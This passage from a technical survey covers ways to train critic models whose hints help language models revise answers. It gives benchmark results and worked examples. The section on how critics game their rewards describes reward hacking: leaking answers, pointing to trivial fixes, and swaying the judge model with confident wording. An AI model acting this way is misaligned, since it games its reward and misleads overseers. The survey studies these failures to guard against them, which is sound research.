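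They take this as evidence for scalable oversight. The CodeContests result supports that interpretation, since GPT-4o was far better there than the critic's base model and still gained 2.4 points. The other two benchmarks provide little evidence about weak critics, because the two models score about the same on them without a critic. On LiveCodeBench, training made the critic less useful to GPT-4o.

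CTRL's reward covers only what the tests check. When Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the programs for LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the revised programs timed out, compared with 10.54% of the originals, although the overall pass rate rose. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because the revised programs are more comprehensive. If so, a user would still have to decide whether the extra running time is worth it.

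### Adding a reward for the verdict

A critic can collect many rewards for correct revisions without being good at judging answers. If the answering model is usually right, a critic that approves everything gets the reward on all the questions the model answered correctly. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested three rewards of this kind on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B. Let V be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards were:

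- V(y1), the correctness of the revision;
- V(y1) − V(y0), the change in correctness;
- a repair reward, which is 1 if the revision fixes a wrong answer, 0.2 if a right answer stays right and 0 if the revision is wrong.

Training on V(y1) or on the change in correctness produced overly cautious critics, which protected right answers but repaired few wrong ones. The effects of these two rewards could hardly have differed much, because when all the critiques in a group address the same first answer, subtracting V(y0) lowers every reward by the same amount and so leaves the advantages unchanged. The repair reward led to more repairs but did little to stop the critic from turning right answers into wrong ones. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

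Critique-RL therefore trains the verdict directly. In its first stage, the reward D is 1 if the critic's verdict on y0 is correct and 0 if it isn't. In its second stage, the reward is

V(y1) + 0.2 · D,

with a KL penalty that keeps the critic close to its state after the first stage. On the MATH competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 36.9% without a critic, 46.1% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 48.6% with Critique-RL. Verdict accuracy was 69.3% for the CTRL critic and 82.8% for the Critique-RL one. When Xi and colleagues skipped the first stage but kept D in the second, they got 47.6% and 79.7%. Most of the benefit thus seems to come from the extra reward, not from having two stages. The researchers report the best results of each run, so one-point gaps may not mean much.

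RefCritic starts from the opposite problem, a critic with accurate verdicts and unhelpful advice. Its reward is

D + λ · R,

where R is the share of eight revisions that are right. R counts only if the first answer was wrong and the critic reported it as wrong. Sampling revisions is expensive, so the researchers trained for 600 steps with λ = 0 and then 300 steps with λ = 1. With Qwen2.5-14B on the 2025 AIME problems, accuracy after revision was 18.5% at the end of the first phase and 21.2% at the end of the second. Continuing with λ = 0 instead gave 19.6%, so the reward for revisions was worth about 1.6 points. It added 1.2 points for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on the same problems but nothing on the 2024 AIME or on olympiad problems. The verdict reward probably did so much of the work because the answering model revised only when the critic reported an error. A more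 accurate verdict is then enough to protect right answers.

RefCritic's reward also slightly favours reporting errors. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability p and a share s of the revisions would succeed. The expected reward is p(1 + λs) for reporting an error and 1 − p for approving the answer. With λ = 1 and s = 0.5, reporting an error has the higher expected reward once p is above 0.4. A critic trained this way may therefore raise some false alarms that a reward for the verdict alone would discourage.

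### Tasks without an answer key

No test can settle whether an essay has improved, so a judge model has to compare the revision with the first answer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, built refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO) on such comparisons. The answering model writes five revisions for each critique, and Qwen-2.5-72B compares each with the first answer, in both orders because position can affect its choice. The reward, called critique utility, is

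CU = average of the preference scores,

where a comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the first answer. RCO doesn't use GRPO. It moves the critic towards a target that multiplies the original probability of each critique by exp(CU/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger β keeps the critic closer to its starting point.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate the critics on dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. With critiques from Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-4 preferred 70.8% of revisions before training and 81.1% after RCO. When they instead trained the same critic on Qwen's preferences between critiques, without using revisions, the figure was 72.3%. This supports judging critiques by the revisions they lead to, though RCO also had the advantage of learning from graded scores instead of pairs.

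However, GPT-4 preferred the revised answer 72.6% of the time even when the answering models made revisions without a separate critic. A second attempt often looks better whatever the hint contains, which adds noise to the critic's reward.

TAISCORE (targeted actionable improvement score), the reward introduced in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tries to separate improvement due to the critique from improvement that would have happened anyway. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the prompt, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. It gives four scores from 1 to 10:

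- critique quality, or whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and possible to act on;
- uptake;
- targeted gain, or whether the revision is better on the issue that the critique raised;
- faithfulness of the critique and the revision to the user's prompt.

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, and only this score is used as the reward. The other four scores are working notes, and no formula connects them to the final score. The judge's instructions call for a low score if the answer improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. To update the critic, GRPO compares the final scores of four critiques of the same first answer. If they were 8, 5, 5 and 2, the mean would be 5, the standard deviation about 2.12 and the advantages about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

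### Alternating between the critic and the learner

The same project also trained the learner, the model that writes the answers. Both the learner and the critic started from Qwen3-8B. The learner revised its answers using the trained critic's critiques, and gpt-oss-120B compared each revision with the first answer without access to the critique. The project then trained the learner with DPO on the pairs in which gpt-oss-120B preferred the revision.

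As the learner improves, it makes different mistakes and can follow harder advice, so a critic trained for the old learner becomes less useful. The researchers therefore alternated between training the critic and training the learner for three rounds. In each round, they froze the learner and updated the critic on 2,000 prompts, then used the new critic to produce 2,000 pairs for the learner. The single-stage versions used the same totals, 6,000 prompts and 6,000 pairs, all at once.

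The table shows the learner's scores when it answers without a critic. The last two columns come from DeepResearch-Gym, a benchmark of research reports, and give the share of reference key points that a report supports or contradicts.

| Source of critiques for the learner's training pairs | WritingBench | Supported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (learner before training) | 72.33 | 71.93% | 1.15% |
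| Untrained 120B critic | 75.41 | 73.46% | 1.11% |
| 8B critic, reward for critique quality only | 75.18 | 74.19% | 1.14% |
| 8B critic, reward for better revisions only | 75.63 | 74.37% | 1.12% |
| 8B critic, TAISCORE | 75.96 | 75.21% | 1.09% |
| 8B critic, TAISCORE with alternating updates | 76.72 | 76.14% | 1.03% |

The 8B critic beat the untrained 120B critic by 0.55 points on WritingBench, and alternating added another 0.76. But the untrained critic accounts for 3.08 points of the total 4.39-point gain, from 72.33 to 76.72. The comparison also doesn't include a learner trained on revisions made without critiques, so it's unclear how much of the 3.08-point gain depended on having a critic.

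The researchers did include that condition in the four-way comparison of revisions described earlier, which they ran before training the learner. Revisions scored 73.30 without a critique, 73.34 with a generic request to improve, 72.88 with a critique of some other answer, and 75.11 with the TAISCORE critic's critique of the answer being revised. This is good evidence that the content of its critiques matters. Revisions with the untrained 120B critic scored only 73.82, barely better than with no critique. That critic probably came so close to the TAISCORE critic after DPO because the filter discards unsuccessful revisions from any critic, which would hide much of the difference between the two.

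Training the critic for a particular learner made a difference of similar size. Critics trained to help Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen3-4B brought Qwen3-8B to 74.62 and 75.08 respectively, below the result with the untrained 120B critic. Of these measures, the rate of contradicted key points is the closest to a measure of honesty. It fell from 1.15% to 1.03%, a drop about the size of the noise between repeated samples.

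### Whether the training judge also marked the results

gpt-oss-120B gave the critic its rewards, chose the learner's training pairs and also served as the untrained critic in the comparison. If it had marked the final answers too, the gains could simply reflect its tastes. The researchers used WritingBench's official evaluator for that, without naming the model. Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *WritingBench*, describe an evaluator fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and report 83% agreement with human judgements for their scoring method. Their benchmark had 1,239 prompts and this experiment used 1,000, so the evaluator may have changed as well. *ACE-RL* (2025) also describes a fine-tuned critic model as the evaluator for a 1,000-prompt version.

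The judge and the evaluator are thus very probably different models, but they aren't fully independent of the rest of the experiment. The WritingBench evaluator probably belongs to the Qwen family, as the learner and the critic do. DeepResearch-Gym uses GPT-4.1-mini, which comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120B. A half-point gap on WritingBench also calls for some caution, because *Writer-R1* (2026) found that some rankings on the benchmark depend on the evaluator. The researchers' error margins of about 0.1 come from sampling answers three times from the same trained model, so they don't account for differences between training runs.

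The best check is a blind comparison by three human annotators on 50 prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the learner trained with the TAISCORE critic on 35 prompts and the one trained with the 120B critic on 7. They preferred alternating updates to a single stage by 36 to 5. The remaining prompts were ties or had no majority. These margins are much clearer than the differences in automatic scores, although the 50 writing prompts don't test honesty or safety.

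The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions with the same instructions as gpt-oss-120B. The two judges agreed on a best candidate for 89.5% of prompts, with ties counted generously, and on 77.9% of the pairs that both ranked. The critiques came from Qwen3-8B, apparently before any critic training. The agreement therefore suggests that the reward was reasonable at the start, but the judges could still diverge once a critic has learned what gpt-oss-120B scores highly.

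### How a critic can game these rewards

The easiest way for a critic to get a correct revision is to write out the answer. In the coat problem, a reward like CTRL's would treat "The customer pays $66" and the hint about percentages the same if both led to a correct revision, and stating the answer would probably do so more reliably. The critic then becomes a second solver. This may be acceptable if it is stronger than the learner, but a weak critic loses its main advantage, which was that it didn't need to solve the problem. The learner may also copy the critic's wrong answers.

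Tang, Xiang and colleagues call this problem answer leakage. They filter their fine-tuning data with rules that remove critiques that risk giving away the solution, but their reinforcement-learning reward doesn't penalize leaking. TAISCORE instructs its critic not to rewrite the response, and the judge could detect it if the critic did. But the scoring instructions don't mention leakage, and a critique that supplies the finished text would look very specific and easy to act on. SCRIT's critiques include a full correction by design, so a trainer would have to remove it before using them as hints. A direct test would be to delete any final answer from the critiques and measure how much revision accuracy falls.

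A critic can also score well by pointing out problems that are easy to fix. The model will almost certainly follow a hint to add a missing heading, and the revision will visibly improve on that point. TAISCORE counters this by requiring the issue to be important, but the judge has to decide what is important. Rewards based only on the revision's overall quality are less vulnerable, because a trivial fix barely changes that quality.

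Another weakness of using judges is that the critic learns whatever raises their scores. RCO's judge doesn't read the critique, so the critic can influence it only through the revision, for example by recommending a style that the judge favours. TAISCORE's judge has to read the critique to decide whether it caused the improvement, so the critic can also influence the judge directly with confident wording. To limit this problem, the project hides the critique when selecting the learner's training pairs, penalises the critic for moving far from its original behaviour, and instructs the judge to give lower scores for unnecessary length. These measures don't help with flaws that the judge can't detect. If a learner's answer contains a misleading claim, a hint that makes the claim sound better supported can score as highly as one that gets it corrected.

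## What a hint should say and whether the model follows it

Rewards can steer a critic towards useful hints, but the trainer still has to decide what a hint may contain. It can include a verdict on whether the answer is right, the location of the error, an explanation of the error, a corrected step or the final answer. The more of these a hint includes, the less the learner has to work out for itself when it revises.

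A bare verdict is the easiest of these hints to produce, but it can do harm. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested this by telling a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. The verdict lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points at the first stage of training and by 8.7 to 9.2 points at the third. The paper concludes that the model treated the verdict as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence about whether the answer was right. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found no detectable effect from telling small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, that their programs had failed. No type of feedback in that study beat sampling new programs with the same budget.

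Larger models do use more detailed hints. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama models up to ten attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, the model either was told only that it was wrong or received an explanation from GPT-4.1 mini, which had seen the correct answer. With explanations, Llama-4-Maverick reached a final accuracy of 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, 26.7 points higher than without them, and 96.5% on GPQA, 10.6 points higher. However, the explanations could include every step except the final answer, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from locating the error, explaining it or giving the fix.

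### Copying the correct steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, changed only the text that the hinted model reads. The learner was Qwen3-1.7B. The critic, a frozen QwQ-32B, read the problem, the reference solution and the learner's numbered steps. When the learner's answer was wrong, the critic kept the steps before the first error unchanged, replaced the faulty step with a correct one, and continued to the final answer in the learner's notation. In a second condition, the hinted model read the reference solution instead of the critic's text. The third condition was GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

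The researchers picked 312 mathematics problems that a much larger model solved reliably but the learner solved in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts. They trained on 282 and tested on the other 30, with twelve answers to each.

| Training signal | Mean accuracy | Majority vote correct | At least one of twelve correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
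| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

The critique led to 129 correct answers out of 360, against 110 for the reference solution. By majority vote, the count is 17 problems against 13, and in the table's last column it is 27 against 26. The twelve answers to a problem tend to be right or wrong together, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 360. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to choose the best checkpoint separately for each method and metric, so the critique's row combines checkpoints from steps 50 and 60, and noise inflates every figure in the table. The gap between GRPO and the two other methods is large enough to take seriously, but the critique's lead over the reference solution is only suggestive.

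Copying the learner's correct steps into the hint matters because the token signal can otherwise penalize them for their wording. Suppose the learner's solution to the coat problem has three steps: (1) the coat costs $80 and the discount is 25%; (2) 80 − 25 = 55; (3) 55 × 1.10 = 60.50. If the critic only writes that step 1 is correct, the hint doesn't include the learner's wording, and the hinted model drifts towards its own. The signal at step 1 is then mildly negative even though the step is correct. A reference solution has the same effect because it also words the correct steps differently.

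If the critic quotes the whole solution and adds a correction at the end, the hinted model tends to repeat the quoted mistake. The signal becomes positive almost everywhere, including at "25", so training would reinforce the error. The hint that worked copies step 1 and replaces the learner's step 2 with "80 − 20 = 60". With this hint, the signal is positive before the error and sharply negative after it.

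Kara and Ersoy suggest that induction heads cause the three patterns. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely. The explanation fits the patterns, but they didn't test it, for instance by switching these heads off. They also illustrate the patterns with plots of individual answers rather than averages over many.

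This kind of critique contains the fix and the final answer, so it is hardly a hint in the usual sense. The experiment in effect compares two complete solutions, one in the learner's own words and one in someone else's. It supports the idea that matching the learner's wording helps, but it doesn't show that an explanation is better than an answer. When the learner reached its length limit before giving an answer, the critic sometimes had to write a new solution, and the signal then looked much like the one from the reference solution.

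### Measuring the token signal at the error

Maniparambil and colleagues, in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, checked over hundreds of answers whether the signal falls where the errors are. They collected wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B and two Olmo-3 models to Knights and Knaves puzzles and to mathematics problems at two levels of difficulty. A grader model marked the sentences where the reasoning went wrong, and two judge models checked each mark. The researchers then averaged the token signal over the 20 tokens after the first marked error and compared it with the signal after twelve sound sentences from the same answer:

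error score = (mean signal after the error − mean signal after sound sentences) / (standard deviation of the signal after sound sentences).

A negative score means the hint lowers the probability of the learner's words more after the error than elsewhere. A second score uses the KL divergence instead of the token signal. It is positive if the hint changes the model's predictions more after the error than elsewhere, regardless of direction.

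Any text that looks like a solution can shift a model's predictions, even if it has nothing to do with the problem. To remove this effect, the researchers also gave the hinted model a placebo hint, taken from another problem. The placebo for a reference solution was another problem's solution of similar length, and the placebo for a critique was a critique of an answer to another problem. They then used

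signal from content = signal with the real hint − signal with the placebo hint.

The table gives the scores for Qwen3-1.7B. The three numbers in each cell are for puzzles, easier mathematics and harder mathematics.

| What the hinted model reads | Change in predictions after the error | Token signal after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17, +0.14, +0.07 | +0.11, −0.14, +0.17 |
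| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75, +0.99, +0.78 | −0.62, −0.90, −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16, +0.25, +0.18 | −0.07, −0.14, −0.07 |

The reference solution had almost no specific effect at the errors, and using Qwen3-8B as the hinted model didn't change this. One exception was Olmo-3-32B on puzzles, where the reference pushed against errors about as hard as GPT-5.2's critique did (−0.41 and −0.43). GPT-5.2 had read the same reference solution before writing its critiques. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires a search, comparing the answer with the solution until the two disagree. A critic does this search as it writes, but a model that only assigns probabilities to an existing answer does not.

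The argument is plausible, but the results for Qwen's own critiques support it only weakly, because their token signal is hard to distinguish from zero. A small critic often can't find the error. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of wrong answers, compared with 22% to 27% for Qwen3-8B and 18% to 21% for Qwen3-1.7B. Even the range for Qwen3-1.7B may overstate its ability to find errors. Its answers ran to about 500 sentences, and a critique could list up to five errors. Five sentences picked at random would land that close to a single marked error about 10% of the time, and more often in an answer with several marked errors.

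The case for GPT-5.2's critiques also has weaknesses. GPT-5.2 was one of the judges that approved the marks behind the error score, so the marks favour errors it can recognise. The researchers therefore repeated the test on ProcessBench, where people had marked the first faulty step, with critiques from GPT-5. The critiques again changed predictions at the error far more than the reference solutions did (+1.25 and +0.80 for two Qwen2.5 models, against +0.18 and +0.27). The token signal was less clear, at −0.55 for one model and +0.13 for the other. The positive value turned negative only when the researchers left out the words the critique had quoted.

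The signal is also uneven across answers. With GPT-5.2's critiques, the token signal after the error moved in the corrective direction in only 46% to 56% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers. The averages come from large shifts in some answers, so a trainer can't count on the signal to oppose the error in any particular answer.

### Quoting the error and explaining it

Each item in these critiques quoted at most ten words and explained in one sentence what was wrong. One problem asked for a residue, a coefficient in complex analysis. The learner answered 0, reasoning that the function had no poles. GPT-5.2 quoted that reasoning and explained that residues also exist at other kinds of singular points. Qwen's own critique also gave a correct reason, but it quoted the final answer and a line from its own instructions, so it didn't show where the error was.

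Maniparambil and colleagues removed one part of the critique at a time to see what each part does. With Qwen3-8B as the hinted model, a quotation without a reason changed the predictions after the error about as much as a full critique did, at least in mathematics. But the token signal for mathematics almost disappeared. It went from −0.96 to −0.22 on easier problems and from −0.62 to +0.03 on harder ones. On puzzles it went from −0.79 to +0.21, so the quotation alone made the learner's faulty reasoning more likely. They conclude that the quotation locates the error and the reason corrects it.

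The division is less clear for Qwen3-1.7B. A reason without a quotation still changed predictions after the error by 0.48 to 0.75. In mathematics, removing the quotation weakened the token signal nearly as much as removing the reason did. Trainers should keep both parts if they can, but if they can keep only one, the reason seems the safer choice.

This use of quotation appears to conflict with Kara and Ersoy's advice not to repeat the wrong step, possibly because the two studies measured different parts of the text. The error score starts after the faulty sentence ends, so it misses any boost that quoting gives to the faulty words. The ProcessBench result suggests that such a boost exists, since the signal turned negative only after the quoted words were removed. Maniparambil and colleagues trained on only the corrective part of these signals, which would also discard a boost to the error.

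The hint mostly made the model more likely to stop and reconsider. On puzzles, at the positions where the critique had the most effect, the most likely next token became a word such as "Wait" or "But" 23.9% of the time after an error and 7.7% of the time after a correct sentence. With the reference solution instead of the critique, the rate was 4.9% in both cases.

The training results are preliminary. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for 100 steps on 320 puzzles with four to eight characters, then tested it on puzzles with nine to eleven.

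| Training method | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO with critiques from GPT-5-mini | 56.4% |
| GRPO with the reference solution | 56.7% |
| Reference solution and critiques from GPT-5-mini | 60.6% |
| Reference solution and the learner's own critiques | 59.3% |

In each step, the critic commented only on wrong answers to puzzles that the learner had also solved at least once, which made up 16 to 18 of the 128 answers. The learner's own critiques added about 6% to the time per step. A separate pilot used four puzzles that Olmo-3-7B-Think had never solved in 64 attempts. The model solved one of them during training with GRPO, and two of the other three during training with the critique method. Each method was run only once, so luck could explain the difference.

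All of these critics were given a verified solution. Usually nothing comparable exists for a misleading or harmful answer, so the results don't indicate how well a critic would find the misleading sentence.

### Why reference solutions can help without locating errors

Kara and Ersoy's learner beat GRPO by almost 11 points when it learned from reference solutions. Maniparambil and colleagues found that such solutions gave almost no corrective signal at the errors, but their learner still gained 5.8 points from them, slightly more than from critiques. These findings are compatible if reference solutions can help without correcting errors. The two papers also agree about where the signal falls, since Kara and Ersoy's plots show that a reference solution spreads it over the whole answer.

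Part of the gain may not come from the reference. Kara and Ersoy turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, for the hinted model but not for the learner. The two would have differed even without a hint. Shrestha and Tessier (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The learner always answered without thinking mode, and the scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

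| Hinted model | Reference in its context | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (learner before training) | None | 35.6% |
| Thinking on | Correct solution | 59.4% |
| Thinking on | None | 60.3% |
| Thinking off | Correct solution | 59.5% |
| Thinking off | Solution to another problem | 67.6% |

When the hinted model had thinking on, the learner gained as much without a reference solution as with one. With thinking off, a solution to the wrong problem worked better than the correct solution. Without any reference, the hinted model with thinking off would have started out identical to the learner, which would have learned nothing from it. So seeing a solution must have changed the hinted model's behaviour in a useful way, whatever problem the solution was for. These results don't show that wrong references are better in general. When Shrestha and Tessier trained on science problems,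 even the correct reference with thinking off raised the average by only about half a point.

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-1.7B, the model Kara and Ersoy used. Training without a reference added 1.80 points on held-out problems, training with an answer to a different problem added 1.67, and training with a polished correct solution added 3.10. They tested the learner with thinking on, which leaves less room for improvement. The polished solution's 1.30-point advantage over training without a reference was not statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of six kinds of reference.

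Maniparambil and colleagues subtract the placebo result from their measurements, which removes this general effect, but training keeps it. A reference solution can therefore score near zero at the errors and still improve the learner.

The length of the answers may matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that a full reference shifted probabilities in favour of correct answers over incorrect ones to the same problem when the learner answered directly, but did the opposite when it answered in thinking mode. Kara and Ersoy trained on direct answers of at most 2,048 tokens, while Maniparambil and colleagues measured much longer ones, with a limit of 16,384 tokens for Qwen. Reference solutions may therefore provide a usable signal for short answers but not for long ones.

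The puzzle experiment needs a further explanation because its reference-based method was designed to cancel the general effect of being shown a solution. In that method, the right-or-wrong reward determines whether an answer becomes more likely, and the reference only adjusts how much each token's probability changes. The reference could help in this way even if it can't identify errors by itself, though nobody has tested this.

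Kara and Ersoy's experiment lacks a condition in which the hinted model has thinking on but no reference, so most of the 11-point gain could come from thinking mode. Their comparison between critiques and reference solutions is less affected, since the hinted model had thinking on in both conditions, but it used only 30 test problems. A condition that gives the model a critique of an answer to a different problem would also be useful.

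### Whether the model follows the hint

Jiang and colleagues tested how well models use feedback that is nearly as good as it can be. A model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model receives the correct answer, the full solution where the dataset has one, and all previous attempts. It must explain the mistake without giving the answer, and a program masks the answer if it appears anyway. The first model then tries again using the whole history, for up to ten rounds. The nine tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and long multiplication, and the models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models.

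Only wrong answers go back for revision, as in the early self-correction studies that relied on the answer key, so the experiment can't measure the harm done when the critic flags a correct answer as wrong.

Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a target accuracy, which a model would reach if it acted on all the sound feedback. Every model levelled off below that target, usually after two to four rounds of rapid improvement. Even the best models remained 15 to 25 percentage points short on the 2024 AIME (roughly five to seven of its 30 problems) and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no model got above 20% when the same task used base 16.

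To find out why questions remained unsolved, the researchers had o4-mini classify Claude's failures on four of the tasks. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude not following the feedback and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample.

A ban on revealing the answer can make feedback on factual questions so vague that not following it is reasonable. In one printed example, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and Llama-4-Scout chose wheat because of Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. GPT-4.1 mini couldn't reveal the expected answer, so it advised the model to find out which crop had really come first. Llama-4-Scout chose wheat again. Wheat is a defensible answer, and the feedback offered no fact against it.

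Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes and found no consistent link to any of them:

- **Confidence.** Models that assigned a high probability to their first answer were not less likely to improve.
- **Familiarity.** Questions about people and things with many Wikipedia page views were no harder or easier to correct.
- **Length of the reasoning.** Llama-4-Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
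- **Particular questions.** Of all the questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, all three failed between 0.7% and 35.7%, depending on the task.

These are mostly correlations, and they rule out simple explanations better than complicated ones. The model may still be copying its earlier wrong answers, which stay in its context. Kara and Ersoy found that quoted mistakes tend to recur. Copying would also fit the partial success of one remedy, in which the researchers sampled 25 new answers and discarded any whose final answer the model had already tried. This improved accuracy, though still not up to the target, while sampling more randomly did little by itself. However, discarding old answers would also help a model that ignored the feedback altogether, so the result doesn't settle whether copying is the cause.

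Later work suggests that strong models have become better at using specific feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on planted errors and users' complaints, and it resolved roughly nine in ten issues after one round of feedback, which sometimes included instructions for the fix. These tasks differ from the AIME problems, on which models were worst at using feedback in 2025, so the results don't show that the plateau has gone. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) examined why repeated attempts turn wrong answers into right ones and attributed 47.7% of the improvements to the feedback. The rest would presumably have happened with different feedback or none.

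The chemistry model that abandoned its correct answers shows the opposite failure. Measuring only how often a model changes its answer after criticism would make this look like excellent uptake. A fair test needs to include false hints on right answers as well as true hints on wrong ones.

If the model follows hints poorly, fine-tuning on filtered revisions mainly wastes computation. In self-distillation, the problem shows up only as a weak or misdirected token signal. Using a larger model to receive the hints may help here, since GPT-5.2's critiques had a stronger effect on Qwen3-8B than on Qwen3-1.7B in nearly every comparison.

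### Keeping the answer out of the hint

A critic can game its reward by leaking the answer in its hint. If the learner copies that answer, its revision shows little about whether it understood its mistake. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, ranks the information given to a hinted model by how much it presupposes the solution. Information that presupposes more of the solution makes the learner more likely to memorise an answer it can't derive without help.

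Leaks are hard to prevent completely. Shrestha and Tessier removed 55 of the 4,953 abstract hints they prepared because those hints revealed the answer. Masking the final answer isn't always enough. For ordinary long multiplication, Jiang and colleagues also had to hide the intermediate products, since adding them gives the answer. Critics that see the reference solution may leak it while explaining an error. In the residue example, GPT-5.2's last item stated that the residue was 1, which was the answer.

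Leaks are a risk in training, but it is less certain that they do damage. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a hinted model that saw only the correct final answer produced a learner 0.6 points better than one trained with no reference, a difference within the margin of error. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) measured how often agents in a simulated service task revealed information that only the hinted model should have had, and found no increase as training went on. Neither experiment used a critic's hints, and neither rules out that a learner might guess answers on familiar questions.

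The three hints below respond to the learner's solution of the coat problem, where step 2 reads 80 − 25 = 55. The effects are predictions based on the studies above, not measurements.

| Hint | Likely revision | Likely token signal |
|---|---|---|
| Good: "Step 2 is wrong. The 25 is a percentage of the price, not a number of dollars." | The learner works out 25% of $80 and gets $66. | Strongly negative at "25" in step 2 |
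| Vague: "There may be a problem with your reasoning. Please check it carefully." | The learner may repeat $60.50 or change the tax instead. | Weak and spread over the whole answer |
| Answer-leaking: "The customer should pay $66." | The learner writes $66, perhaps with working that doesn't lead there. | Negative mainly at "60.50" in step 3 |

The leaked answer points to the wrong step. Step 3 correctly adds 10% to $55 to get "60.50", but the $55 was already wrong. Maniparambil and colleagues cite a similar finding, in which a model whose hint contained only the final answer gave no signal at the intermediate steps where the learner needed guidance.

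The vague hint would also fit a correct solution equally well. A learner that had reached the correct answer of $66 would have no specific claim to check, and might change its answer just because it received a hint. The good hint makes a claim about a particular step, so if step 2 read 80 × 0.75 = 60, the learner could tell that the hint didn't apply. The good hint also refers to the step by number and doesn't repeat the equation 80 − 25 = 55, which should reduce the risk that the hinted model copies it.

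## Training on the revised answers

Once a learner has revised its answer by following a hint, the most direct way to use the revision is to train the learner on it as ordinary text. The trainer then has to decide what the learner sees beside the question. Leaving out the hint makes the learner produce the revised answer without it, but also removes the explanation of what went wrong.

### Fine-tuning on the revision alone

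Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call the plainest version imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). It repeats four steps:

1. The learner answers a question and receives feedback in words.
2. It reads the question, its answer and the feedback, and writes revisions.
3. A selection step keeps a revision that makes good use of the feedback.
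4. Supervised fine-tuning raises π(y1 | x), with the feedback and the first answer left out of the input.

The main test was summarisation. Fine-tuning on revisions worked better than fine-tuning on summaries written by people, even though the human summaries were of higher quality. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the model's own revisions are easier for it to imitate. Combined with learning from binary feedback, ILF brought a GPT-3 model's summaries to roughly human level. On a simpler task, removing specified words from a text, only models with 175 billion parameters used the feedback accurately, though much smaller models now follow specific hints much of the time.

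Step 3 can go wrong without anyone noticing. In 2022, two members of the same group chose revisions by their similarity to the feedback, a heuristic that Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) mention in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*. A revision of the coat answer could look very similar to the hint because it repeats the whole sentence about percentages, yet still give the wrong answer, $60.50. In mathematics, checking revisions against an answer key avoids this problem. Constitutional AI also fine-tunes on revisions.

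Without the hint, the training example no longer contrasts the two answers. It contains a correct solution to the coat problem but doesn't identify the percentage as the learner's original mistake, so the learner has to pick up the lesson from many such solutions. The revision can also still refer to the hint. If y1 begins "You're right, the discount is a percentage", fine-tuning on it teaches the learner to accept a correction that nobody has made. A trainer should ask for revisions that make sense to a reader who has seen only the question.

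### Finding solutions to hard training problems

Self-training without a critic also samples answers, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. It collects many solutions to easy problems and few to hard ones, and the imbalance grows with each round. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a critic to get more solutions to hard problems. They fine-tuned a Llama3-8B critic on 76,321 critiques annotated by GPT-4o, and gave the learner, also a Llama3-8B, about 8,000 examples of how to revise.

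In each of three rounds, the learner sampled five or ten answers per problem. Correct answers went straight into the training set. The critic commented only on wrong answers, which the learner then revised, so the critic's feedback could not spoil a correct answer. Correct revisions were also added to the training set as plain question-and-answer pairs. Each round restarted fine-tuning from the original model to limit overfitting. The table gives accuracy with one answer per question, with and without the critic at test time.

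| Training of the learner | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, with critic | MATH, alone | MATH, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.8% | 63.3% | 17.2% | 24.3% |
| Self-training without a critic | 64.6% | 70.2% | 20.2% | 27.0% |
| Self-training with the critic | 75.5% | 75.8% | 31.3% | 31.4% |

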